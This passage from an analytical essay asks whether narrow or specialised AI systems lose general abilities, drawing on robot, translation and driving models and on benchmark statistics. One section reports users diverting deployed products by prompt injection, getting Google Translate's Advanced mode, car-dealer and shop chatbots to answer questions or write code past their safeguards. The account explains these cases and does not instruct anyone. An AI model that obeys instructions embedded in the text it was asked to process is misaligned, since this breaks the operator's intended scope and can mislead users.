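| Public information signs | 62 | 24 | 30 |

OpenVLA did as well as the original model on colours and worse on everything else, though only slightly worse on numbers, where the original was also weak. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that performance on colours held up because colour is useful for controlling a robot and appears throughout the robot data, whereas traffic signs do not. The comparison is inexact because the two models answered in different ways, but they did so in every category, so this cannot explain why only the colour score didn't fall.

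We would expect this pattern if training penalized unused abilities, since the ability that helped with the task stayed and the others declined. But the cause is probably different, because robot training, unlike the penalty on neurons, doesn't normally penalize unused abilities heavily. More likely, it overwrote them. To produce movements, training had to change weights that other abilities also relied on, and because no example required knowledge of traffic signs, nothing in the training reversed those changes.

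Experiments by Huang and colleagues support the first part of this explanation. When they froze the language layers of a robot model, its success rate on familiar tasks fell from 13.5% to zero in one simulator. With a different model and simulator, it fell from 83% to 29%. Learning to control a robot evidently requires changes to the layers that handle language. Freezing parts of the vision system, however, often helped. Huang and colleagues measured only robot tasks, so their results don't show what happened to the models' language abilities.

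Overwriting a model's abilities by training it on a new task removes them less dependably than a penalty for keeping them. The training affects an ability only to the extent that it changes the weights the ability needs, and developers can limit those changes.

### Robots that keep their general abilities

Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, avoided most of the damage with two changes to the training. They wrote the robot's movements as ordinary text, such as an instruction to move forward by 4.2 centimetres, so that the new data resembled what the model already knew. They also used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers that adjusts their effect. The resulting controller, VLM2VLA, kept more than 85% of the original model's performance on questions about pictures. Its score for reading documents fell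 from 80.6 to 78.4, and its score for reading charts rose from 55.1 to 58.3.

To find out which change mattered, they trained another version of VLM2VLA that replaced the digits in its movement commands with rarely used symbols. This version kept its scores about as well as the original, so the low-rank training did most to preserve the model's general abilities. The wording of the commands had more effect on how well the robot could use those abilities. When asked to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character, VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of trials and the version with symbols in 30%. VLM2VLA could also often follow an instruction to pick up a carrot in Spanish, Mandarin or Hindi, although the robot data had no instructions in those languages.

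The robot training had not rewarded recognising cartoon characters. The ability came from the general model and was available through the robot's normal interface, so the robot did not lack it in any sense.

Yu and colleagues instead used two copies of the same vision-language model. One copy stays frozen, while the other learns to control the robot and can draw on the first copy's internal activity. In a simulator, this system had a success rate of 64.5%, compared with 55.2% for a single retrained model and 58.8% when training changed both copies. The complete system outputs only movements, but it contains an intact general model, much as Wan 2.5 contained a language model that could do the mathematics.

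Drexler expected optimisation to remove abilities that the task doesn't need. These developers are working to keep them because their robots do better with them, especially on unfamiliar objects and instructions. This is consistent with his argument, which was about bounded tasks, because following any instruction that a person might give is hardly a bounded task. The drawbacks he had in mind are also real. VLM2VLA typically took about six seconds to generate each round of movements, and running two copies of a model takes extra computing power. Yu and colleagues have already tried training a single model to imitate the pair, so developers may still give up some of these abilities to save time and computing power.

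### Lost, suppressed or unreachable

A poor score after specialisation can mean that an ability is lost, suppressed or unreachable. It is lost if the model relearns it no more easily than a similar model that never had it. It is suppressed, and so latent, if much of the mechanism remains and brief training would let that mechanism affect the output again. It is unreachable if the model would still show it given a different prompt or a suitable way to answer.

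Some of the worst scores in robot research probably belong in the last group. Hancock and colleagues gave OpenVLA a dozen tests of picture understanding, and it scored zero on ten of them. One was the English version of MMBench, a multiple-choice test on which the original vision-language model had scored 66.2. On the Chinese version, OpenVLA scored 43.0 and the original 55.7. A model that had lost its understanding of pictures should fail in both languages, so unless the zero is a mistake, something about the English version must have stopped OpenVLA from giving answers that counted. Hancock and colleagues treat the zeros as a sign of forgetting, but neither they nor Yu and colleagues, who worked with Qwen3-VL, did any retraining to find out whether the abilities would come back.

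Kachaev and colleagues examined the model's internal activity as well as its scores. They froze OpenVLA's visual layers and trained a linear probe, a single simple layer, on top of them to sort photographs into 100 categories. The probe's accuracy shows how easily information about the categories can be read from the visual layers' activity. It was 79.9%, and 77.5% after further ordinary robot training. The visual layers therefore still distinguish objects well, and the researchers concluded that most of the damage is in the middle and later layers, which combine pictures with words. However, the probe learns the category names from its own labelled examples, so it can't show whether the model still connects a picture with the right word.

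Results from their repair method support the same conclusion. While training OpenVLA on 1,400 robot demonstrations, they also trained its internal image features to resemble those of a separate, frozen vision model. This improved its choices of colours and shapes but helped little with most other symbols. Perhaps the model could again represent a weather icon clearly but still could not link it to its meaning. The researchers suspect their data were too few and too uniform to restore rarer concepts.

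A more direct way to look for a suppressed ability is to retrain the model and time how long the ability takes to return, as Michaud and colleagues did with their pruned networks. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports such a test on Pi0, a robot model that had learned from broad data. The researchers taught Pi0 a series of tasks, then returned to one it had apparently forgotten. They kept the vision and language part of the network as it stood after the next task, retrained the model on the earlier task, and counted the training steps. Pi0 regained its best earlier performance in 6% to 11% of the original training time, while a small network with no broad training beforehand needed 33% to 187%.

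So a skill can nearly disappear from a robot's behaviour while most of what it needs remains in the weights. The faster relearning may be partly due to practice on the later task, which resembled the earlier one. The test also covered only robot skills. None of these studies compared how quickly a robot model relearns to answer questions about pictures with how quickly a similar model learns to do so for the first time.

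Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, restored that ability, but their method cannot answer the question. They started with PaliGemma, a vision-language model, and π<sub>0.5</sub>, a robot model derived from it. PaliGemma scored 53.8% on a test of questions about pictures, and π<sub>0.5</sub> scored 8.2%. By merging the weights of the two, they produced a model that scored 48.7%. Its success rates on three sets of simulated robot tasks ranged from 88% to 93%, compared with 88% to 96% for π<sub>0.5</sub>.

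For each layer, they subtracted the original weights from the robot model's weights to get the change that robot training had made. They then split this change into many simple components and chose how much of each to keep:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_{\text{original}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\,\sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each product *σ<sub>k</sub>u<sub>k</sub>v<sub>k</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup> is one component of the change, and its coefficient *α<sub>k</sub>* lies between 0 and 1. Setting every coefficient to 1 gives the robot model, and setting them all to 0 gives the original.

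Even if robot training had erased all knowledge of language from the robot model, setting the coefficients to zero would bring it back, because the formula contains the original weights. Recovering language this way doesn't show that the robot model kept it, just as restoring a file from a backup doesn't show that the damaged disk still held a copy. To show that the ability had stayed inside, the researchers would have to recover it from the robot model alone.

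The merged model shows that one network of this size can have both sets of abilities, so a lack of room does not explain why robot training damaged language. But movement and language are hard to separate, and seem to be spread across the same weights, like the two tasks in the pruned networks. When the researchers kept only the 16 largest components of the change in each layer, the robot never succeeded, and its success rate passed 90% only when they kept about 1,000 of them. Mixing the two models in equal proportions throughout left the robot unable to do any of the tasks and recovered little of the language.

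### Translation models

Translation was one of Drexler's examples, and developers now often build translation systems by specialising a general language model. In *Tower+*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) tested several such systems on general abilities. In one test, each system answered difficult requests from users, and its score was how often a language model judged its answer better than that of Qwen 2.5, a strong general model. The other test used a program to check whether each system followed 541 instructions, such as formatting rules.

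| Results from Rei and colleagues | Parameters (billions) | Wins against Qwen 2.5 (%) | Instructions followed (%) | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA-R (translation) | 13 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 81.0 |
| GemmaX (translation) | 9 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 84.3 |
| Tower-v2 (translation) | 70 | 4.0 | 51.2 | 86.4 |
| Gemma 2 (general) | 9 | 13.4 | 66.9 | 81.9 |
| Tower+ (both) | 9 | 33.5 | 83.8 | 86.3 |
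| Qwen 2.5 (general) | 72 | 50.0 | 88.4 | 84.7 |
| Tower+ (both) | 72 | 54.5 | 89.0 | 86.7 |

GemmaX translated better than Gemma 2, a general model of the same size, but followed almost no instructions. This comparison gives only a rough idea of how specialisation can affect general ability, because the general models in the table had extra training in following instructions, which a translation model's starting point may have lacked. Some of the gap may therefore reflect an ability GemmaX never had.

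The zeros have the same weakness as those for the robots. Rei and colleagues found that ALMA-R and GemmaX could not translate when the request included other instructions, such as how to write dates, so they had to remove those instructions. Both models also often stopped after the first paragraph or two of a longer text, which the researchers attributed to training on too rigid a format. A model this inflexible might still have the ability to do arithmetic but be unable to use it in response to ordinary requests. The researchers measured scores and did not retrain the models to look for suppressed abilities, so the results support only the claim that the models did not display these abilities on the prompts tried.

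The researchers' own model, Tower+, kept its general abilities because they trained it to. Only about 22% of the 1.3 million examples in its main fine-tuning stage involved translation, and the rest included mathematics, programming and answering questions. An earlier stage, with 32 billion tokens of mostly ordinary and translated text, had improved the nine-billion-parameter model's translation by 3.3 points across all its languages but made it worse at general requests. A later stage, in which the model learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, improved both. Tower+ was trained on many tasks besides translation, so it is not a narrow system, even if a company uses it only to translate. The researchers had a commercial reason to keep its general abilities, because customers want translations that use their own terminology and formats, and a system that can't follow instructions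 is less useful to them.

*TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar choice by Google's translation researchers, who specialised Gemma 3, a family of general models that also accept pictures. The largest model's error score, on a scale from 0 (best) to 25, fell from 4.04 to 3.09. The researchers took 30% of the fine-tuning data from Gemma 3's general training to preserve the models' ability to follow instructions. In a later stage, they rewarded both good translations and good performance on other tasks, including reasoning.

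The training that turned Gemma 3 into TranslateGemma used no pictures, yet the models could still translate text in photographs, such as signs. The largest model's error score on this task fell from 2.03 to 1.58, while the middle-sized model improved on this measure and got worse on another. In contrast, robot training, which uses pictures all the time, had left Qwen3-VL unable to answer simple questions about them. Whether a general model keeps an ability therefore seems to depend less on whether the new training uses that ability than on how much the training changes the model's weights and the kind of output it produces. TranslateGemma's new task was close to what Gemma 3 could already do, and it still had to answer in text. It can probably still write a simple computer program, but the technical report gives no scores for programming or any other general ability, before or after the specialisation.

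## Observations of deployed products

Google's researchers published no scores for TranslateGemma outside translation, but in early 2026 members of the public began informally testing Google Translate on other tasks. Deployed products are messier evidence than experiments because companies seldom disclose exactly which model they run and can change it without notice. They do show what people can get a system to do through its normal interface, which is the test for absence in use.

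### Google Translate's two modes

*Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* (Yao, 2025) announced on 12 December that Google Translate's text translation was now built with Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models. The company wanted better translations of idioms such as "stealing my thunder", which make little sense when translated word for word. The update began in the United States and India, for translation between English and nearly 20 other languages. Users can choose between the Gemini-based mode, called Advanced, and the older Classic mode.

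In February 2026, users found that Google Translate's Advanced mode sometimes answered a question in the text instead of translating it. A system has to understand a text to translate it well. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) explains that the system can then mistake part of the text for an instruction. This is called prompt injection. Advanced mode did a simple sum, named the capital of France and described what happened in Beijing in 1989. When one user tried reworded algebra problems from a standard test, it usually gave no answer, and some of the answers it did give were wrong.

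Most of these answers required little beyond what a translator needs. Drexler expected a good translation system to have knowledge of the world, which would include capital cities. Following an instruction is further from the task, since a translator only has to translate the instruction. The tests of ALMA-R and GemmaX suggested that some specialised translation models can hardly follow instructions. Algebra is further still, but a single report with no count of right and wrong answers can't show that Advanced mode is competent at it.

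Classic mode, a rough control, was unaffected, according to Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot*. Both modes take typed text and return text, so the input and output formats can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that only Advanced mode runs on a model that learned to follow instructions. The models probably also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. It also can't show whether brief training would teach Classic mode's model to answer questions.

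Other users had trouble reproducing the behaviour. One user got an answer to the same question only about half the time, and on 10 February another got nothing but ordinary translations. Several saw the behaviour on a computer but not on a phone, so Google may have been using different models for different devices. Android Central found that it mostly occurred with certain languages, such as Chinese and Japanese. Google had not commented when either outlet wrote about it.

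Nobody outside Google has confirmed which model was answering. "Built with Gemini" could mean a full Gemini model or a smaller one derived from it. When asked, Advanced mode described itself as a large language model trained by Google. This is weak evidence, because a model can produce such a sentence without any knowledge of itself, and Advanced mode also produced a sentence about its hair with a blank for the colour.

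Sun and Miceli-Barone had seen similar behaviour before. In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024), they tested several families of language models on translation and found that instructions in the text could divert the models from translating it. Under some conditions, larger models were easier to divert, so a company that upgrades to a larger model for better translations may also make its product less narrow.

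Google also has a reason to keep a simpler model. Engadget's *Google Translate now offers Gemini-assisted translations* reports that when the app first offered a choice, the options were "Fast", for speed and efficiency, and "Advanced", for accuracy. Drexler expected this kind of pressure for efficiency to favour narrow systems, but here it seems to have kept an older system in use rather than removed abilities from a general one.

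### Shop assistants that do other work

Customer-service chatbots provide clearer examples of abilities far from a product's task. A Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, used a chatbot to answer customers' questions on its website. Landymore recounts in *Car Dealership Disturbed When Its AI Is Caught Offering Chevys for $1* that a software engineer named Chris White noticed the chatbot was "powered by ChatGPT" and asked it to write a program in Python. It did, and other visitors got it to explain the *Communist Manifesto*. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering assistant also wrote Python code.

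These assistants wrote code through their normal interface, a task far from selling cars or burritos. The Chevrolet chatbot was a narrow product running on a general model, so it doesn't contradict Drexler's claim about narrow systems.

Amazon's shopping assistant, called Rufus until May 2026, is harder to interpret because it uses several models. Amazon says these include Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova and a custom model trained on knowledge from its store, and that software chooses among them for each request. In March 2026, a user asked the assistant how to turn readings from touch sensors into data for a robot. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* reports that the assistant gave a correct formula.

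When Tom's Hardware tried other questions, the assistant compared two types of computer processor on the first attempt, which is close to its task because the shop sells computers. It began to answer a question about whether the AI boom would collapse, then stopped abruptly, and most of the other attempts failed. A filter may have interrupted that answer when the model could have continued. The failures are harder to explain, since the assistant may have refused or passed the question to a model that couldn't answer it.

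The chief executive of Fullpath, the company that supplied the Chevrolet chatbot, also said that most visitors could not divert it, although some had tried for hours. But a safeguard that stops 99 attempts in 100 still lets the ability appear occasionally. A product built on a general model can be reliably narrow only if its safeguards stop every input that would bring out a distant ability, including inputs that nobody has thought of yet.

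### A route planned on Earth for a vehicle on Mars

Drexler's example was a language-translation system that could not guide a vehicle. In December 2025, Claude, a model that can translate, planned two drives for NASA's Mars rover Perseverance. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), published by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover for NASA.

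Operators cannot steer the rover with a joystick, because a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars. Instead, they study the terrain and set a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, for the rover to follow. For these drives, Claude did this planning using orbital images and slope data. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, then laid out a continuous path with waypoints.

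Before Claude could plan the drive, JPL's engineers had to supply data and experience from years of driving the rover, as Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own draft and revised the waypoints. It then wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a specialised language for controlling rovers.

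The engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars. They also made minor changes. Ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side of one narrow corridor, and the engineers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had.

Claude chose where the rover should go but did not control its wheels from moment to moment. Between waypoints, a separate system called AutoNav helps the rover steer around obstacles. Claude could revise its plan before the rover moved, whereas a car driver has to react at once. The second drive took two and a half hours at an average of about 100 metres an hour, while a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 100 metres in about seven seconds.

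Both drives succeeded, but engineers checked every command and AutoNav was on board, so success alone is weak evidence of the quality of Claude's plan. The engineers changed very little of the plan, which is better evidence. Still, there were only two drives, and neither account compares Claude's routes with routes human planners drew for the same ground, or with a simple method such as a straight line that avoids steep slopes.

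The rover already accepted written commands, so format was not an obstacle. But Claude had learned from a broad range of data and could interpret images and write code, and the engineers supplied the specialised knowledge. The drives are therefore not evidence that training on translation alone would teach a system to plan a route.

### Language models that drive on roads

Driving requires much faster decisions, and developers have built systems for it on models that already handle language and images. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu et al., 2024) describes one from Waymo, a self-driving car company. Waymo fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 Nano-1, a small model from the family Google later used for Translate, on recordings of driving.

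EMMA's inputs are pictures from cameras around the car and text, which includes a direction such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions written as numbers. Its output is also text, a list of coordinates for the car to follow, which other software converts into steering and acceleration. The researchers wrote positions as ordinary text rather than special symbols so that EMMA could reuse as much as possible of what Gemini had learned.

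They also trained a version of EMMA from random weights, which makes it possible to measure the head start. On nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes, each version predicted the car's path over the next three seconds. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual positions.

| System | Average error on nuScenes (metres) |
|---|---|
| EMMA, starting from random weights | 0.37 |
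| Ego-MLP, a simple network that uses the car's own recent motion | 0.35 |
| EMMA, starting from Gemini | 0.32 |
| EMMA, with extra training on Waymo's own driving data | 0.29 |

Starting from Gemini reduced the error by about 14%. What Gemini had already learned made driving easier to learn, so the strongest grade of absence doesn't hold for this general model on driving, the task in Drexler's example. But Gemini had learned from images as well as text, so this doesn't show that language alone would help a driving system, let alone translation.

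The size of the advantage is also hard to interpret. Ego-MLP did better than the version of EMMA that started from random weights, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that many nuScenes scenes can be solved by continuing the car's past motion. nuScenes has only about 19,000 training examples, compared with 24 million in Waymo's own planning data. Earlier training tends to help most when new data are scarce, as it did with Python programs, so the gain might be smaller with Waymo's data.

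Another of their experiments suggests that EMMA directly uses what Gemini learned about written language. When EMMA listed the lanes ahead, it did better if it grouped the coordinates with brackets, semicolons and the word "and" than if it wrote only the numbers. These additions, together with some other redundant words, improved lane-finding scores by up to 10%. The researchers attribute the improvement to Gemini's earlier training on language.

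EMMA can also describe the weather and the road, point out a pedestrian who may be about to cross, and explain its next move. Training it to write down important objects, their behaviour and a general decision before it writes out its path improved its planning by 6.7%. Describing the scene in general terms did not affect planning. By Drexler's reasoning, a developer short of computing power should drop the general description and keep the other steps only if the improvement is worth the delay.

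Waymo's researchers note that large models respond slowly, which makes them hard to run on board a car. In a faster version of EMMA, they shortened the planned paths and removed the written reasoning. This narrows the system's output, but it doesn't show that the underlying abilities are gone from its weights. They also suggest training a smaller model to imitate EMMA's driving, which would be more likely to produce a model without those abilities.

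*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an Nvidia system that keeps the written reasoning and is still fast enough for a car. The system is built on Cosmos-Reason, a model for images and language that Nvidia had trained further on 3.7 million questions about pictures and videos. Before planning a path, it writes a short explanation that links what it has observed to a driving decision. A separate component then turns the plan into a smooth path. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 1.4 metres. Nvidia has tested the system on city streets.

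The version that reasons in writing planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than one that only predicted a path. Nvidia also rewarded explanations that matched what the car then did, which improved the match by 37%. This system's task therefore includes language, but only a small part of it. Its explanations must be about lanes, traffic and other road users, and the researchers criticise vague remarks about sunny weather or wide roads.

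It is unclear whether EMMA or Alpamayo-R1 can still translate a paragraph or write a program. Hwang and colleagues tested EMMA on planning, finding objects, mapping lanes and spotting blocked roads, and the main results for Alpamayo-R1 concern driving and explanations of driving. Some robot controllers lost most of their general abilities in training and others kept them, so either outcome is possible. EMMA still answers in ordinary text, which probably helps to preserve its language ability, but fine-tuning on millions of driving examples could have damaged that ability. Asking both systems a few questions unrelated to driving would be an easy first test, and brief retraining would show whether any missing abilities were latent.

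### Dedicated systems and missing reports

Many widely used products still run on networks trained for one task. Examples include chess networks, the protein model AlphaFold, dedicated speech recognisers, and weather networks, which use the state of the atmosphere at thousands of points to predict its state some hours later. Nobody seems to have reported abilities far from the training task in these networks, such as a weather network playing chess or a chess network translating.

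This is what Drexler's claim predicts, but missing reports are strong evidence only if somebody would probably have noticed and reported the ability. Let *A* mean that a system has some distant ability, and *N* that nobody has reported it. Suppose that people have made *n* attempts that could have revealed the ability, and that if it exists, each attempt has a probability *q* of bringing it out and leading to a public report. If the attempts are independent and nobody makes false reports, then

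$$\frac{P(A\mid N)}{P(\text{not }A\mid N)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}\times(1-q)^n$$

The first fraction on the right gives the odds before accounting for the lack of reports. If *q* is 1%, then 500 attempts without a report reduce those odds by a factor of about 150. Ten attempts reduce them by only about 10%, and with no attempts the odds don't change, however many people use the product.

For weather and protein networks, *n* is close to zero because hardly anyone tests them for unrelated abilities. To test whether a weather model can translate, meteorologists would have to encode English sentences as air pressures and then decode the output. The training data and objectives of these networks give strong reason to believe they can't translate, but years of trouble-free forecasts add almost no further evidence.

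Speech recognisers are different because people dictate questions, sums and instructions to them all the time. If a recogniser often wrote down the answer instead of the question, users would quickly notice. The lack of such reports is therefore good evidence that dedicated recognisers don't answer questions in ordinary use, but it is weak evidence about whether an unusual recording or brief training could make them do so. The same reasoning applies to Classic mode in Google Translate, since people have long pasted questions into the service. There is also evidence from users who looked for the behaviour in February 2026, found it in Advanced mode and reported none in Classic.

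Google Translate also shows that ordinary use is a poor way to search for unexpected abilities. *New AI-powered live translation and language learning tools in Google Translate* (Sheets, 2025) reports that people translate around a trillion words a month with Google's services. Advanced mode handled only some of this, but even 1% would be ten billion words a month. Yet the press didn't report that it answered questions until February, about eight weeks after Google announced the change. Most people who saw an odd reply before then could easily have taken it for a bad translation.

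Attempts also have to be varied. If Google sent one group of users to a model that never answered questions, a thousand attempts by that group would reveal nothing about the model serving everyone else. Repeating one unsuccessful wording a thousand times has much the same problem. In both cases the attempts are not independent, so the formula would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence from a lack of reports.

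The existing reports over-represent successes. People share a screenshot of a car dealer's chatbot writing a program, but few share refusals, so nobody can tell from the screenshots how often such requests succeed. Fullpath's logs could provide that figure for its own chatbot because they also record the failures.

Evidence about a product can go out of date while its name stays the same. Before December 2025, a user could reasonably have inferred from years of experience that Google Translate did not answer questions. That experience came from the older models, so it did not show what Advanced mode would do.

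## Whether the reasoning holds for general-purpose models

Drexler did not foresee the kind of model behind Google Translate's Advanced mode. His report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2. Looking back in 2023, he wrote that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Language models had since shown that a single general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

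He still thought the report described AI well. Developers were adapting general models to particular tasks through fine-tuning and prompting. He counted this as specialisation and called the resulting focus flawed but bounded. He also still held that people can often infer, within bounds, what an opaque system knows and can do, though his only comment on this claim was that current applications of language models were consistent with it.

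That comment is about applications, meaning what systems do when people use them as intended. A service can stick to its task for years even though its model can do much more. The car dealer's chatbot, for example, wrote a Python program. The comment is also weaker than the 2019 claim that distant abilities are "reliably absent", which is a prediction about every distant ability. By contrast, people can "often" infer a model's scope "within bounds" if they can name a few things it cannot do.

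In 2019, Drexler argued that packing every ability into one system would make it extremely complex. In 2023, he thought that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened this argument. His argument that systems will lack unneeded abilities because they take resources has the same weakness, since it has little force when keeping those abilities takes few resources.

### When the task is nearly everything

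Drexler's two examples involve four abilities: vision, theorem proving, translation and guiding a vehicle. Anthropic's Claude models now have all four, at least in part. Claude can translate, and it interpreted images of Mars to plan two of the Perseverance rover's drives. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude in November 2026 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

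Claude is not a narrow system, so none of this refutes the claim about narrow systems. But we can infer almost nothing about a model like Claude from that claim, because hardly any task that someone would think to test is far from what its training rewards.

The reasoning might apply to general-purpose models if a skill counts as more distant when less of the training data bears on it. English prose and popular programming languages would then be close, and rare languages and obscure crafts would be distant. But outsiders can't apply this measure, because developers seldom publish their training data. It would also be a poor guide to which abilities a model lacks, because a small share of the data can contribute much of an ability. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, documents making up about 0.3% of the training text accounted for most of a model's ability to translate.

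### What common factors in test scores imply

Another approach is to predict an untested ability from the tested ones. Across the many models researchers have tested, those that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, tend to do well on the others. Researchers measure this pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, then the sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. If a few of these sums, called components, account for nearly all the variation, a few numbers per model are enough to reconstruct most of its scores.

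*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) applied this method to 77 openly available models from 21 families. Three components explained about 97% of the variation in test scores. The first was roughly an average of all the tests, the second gave more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.

These models are now old, but later work with harder tests found a similar pattern. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* is an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The first component captured about half the variation in scores, and every test counted positively towards it. The second was only borderline significant, and models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and completing office tasks but weaker at understanding video and at very hard mathematics.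 The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Claude, which explains the title.

The share of the first component depends heavily on which tests and models go into the analysis. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, got 90% from 19 models and five tests, whereas the figure for batteries of human cognitive tests is typically 40% to 60%. Much of this share simply restates how strongly the tests correlate. If every pair among *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share is

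$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

For eight models from 2023 and early 2024, Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.90 across four tests. The formula gives 92.5% for the first component's share of the variation, and the measured share was 92%. For models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering, the average correlation was 0.43 and the share was 64%. The drop could mean that abilities are becoming less closely related, but the second group contained only four models. Four models can differ along at most three components, so the first component would hold at least a third of the variation even if the tests had nothing in common. Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

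To see what a common factor implies for an ability that nobody has tested, suppose that a model's score on one test is *z* standard deviations above the average for all models. If its correlation with a second test is *r*, the best straight-line prediction for the second score, and the typical error of that prediction, are

$$\hat z_{\text{new}} = r\,z,\qquad \text{error}=\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. If we treat 0.68 as an ordinary correlation, a model that is two standard deviations above average in one category should be about 1.4 above average in another, give or take 0.7. So if a model leads on everything people have measured, it would be unwise to assume it is mediocre at an untested ability.

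Drexler's default, that a system lacks an untested ability unrelated to its task, is a reasonable starting assumption for a narrow system. For a leading general model, it is reasonable to assume nearly the reverse, that the model will do better than most other models on such an ability.

However, a model can do better than other models and still be unable to do the task. Correlations describe how models compare with one another. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with scores on other tests. A common factor therefore cannot reveal an ability that all current models lack.

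The choice of models also inflates the correlations. Epoch AI gives the example of the tests run by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. These cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart would rank the same way on almost any test. The comparison also leaves out most narrow systems. Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may score low on its index of general capability even if they are very capable in their own field. The chess network MAIA-3 predicts human moves better than GPT-3.5 but couldn't take a test of general knowledge. Adding enough systems like it would weaken the common factor.

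Epoch AI considers two explanations for the factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, performance on seemingly unrelated tasks depends on a single underlying ability, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but improve together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

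In a deep world, a strong model should be good even at skills that no customer has asked for, but in a contingent world it may well lack them. Drexler's reasoning would still apply there, but because developers have widened the task focus enormously, his claim about missing abilities would hold only for skills that nobody has found worth training.

Epoch AI took the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer use and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. They are exceptional at it now, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows, but that may be because Anthropic has since trained them for mathematics. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data to be stronger evidence, although developers might spend heavily even if training on one task helped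 a great deal with others.

It also proposes testing this directly by finding a benchmark for an unusual skill, confirming that no model has trained on it, and checking whether the scores follow the common factor. But it is hard to know which skills are unusual for a model whose training data are secret.

### Uneven skill

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), who criticize the idea of general intelligence, expect AI to combine superhuman performance in some areas with failures that almost no human would make. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. They argue that no single scale can rank all intelligent systems, because there are countless goals and environments and no neutral way to weigh them against one another.

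They agree with Drexler about narrow systems. A self-driving car could not make a legal chess move if someone held a board up to its camera, they write, and the best chess program could not find its way to city hall. But they reject a sharp division between narrow and general systems, because every system, including humans, is narrow in some respects. People cannot sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

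Their argument is strongest where abilities correlate weakly, but the benchmark scores of language models correlate strongly. They have a reply to this in their discussion of IQ tests. Puzzle-solving may go along with other mental abilities in humans, but a machine that scores well on an IQ test need not have those other abilities. Likewise, the correlations between benchmarks were found in models that developers built in similar ways, trained on similar data and judged by similar tests, so they may not extend to tasks of a different kind.

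A single failure is weak evidence that an AI system lacks an ability. Small changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make an image classifier mislabel it, even though the classifier reliably recognises objects in a huge range of ordinary pictures. When a person fails an easy task, that is good evidence that they can't do a harder task of the same type, but an AI system's failure may only reveal an isolated blind spot.

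In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a more systematic unevenness. They write that AI has improved rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, leaving a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

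One would expect such a gap if training determines ability. Developers can automatically reward a model for a program that passes its tests or a proof that passes a computer check, but they have no similarly easy way to reward a good choice of research question. The rejected papers do not show that the ability is absent, because reviewers also reject many papers by people who can do research, and a rejection doesn't show how far short a paper fell. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly as models improve.

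Data from inside AI companies also suggest that benchmark scores overstate what models can do in messier work. Some forecasters use a model's score on Epoch AI's index to estimate the longest task it can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

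Part of this difference may come from the kinds of task employees give to a model. Even so, it is a reason for caution about using a common factor to predict performance on work unlike the benchmarks. The models did worse than predicted, but a model that can do an hour of real research work still has some competence at it.

### How quickly an absence can expire

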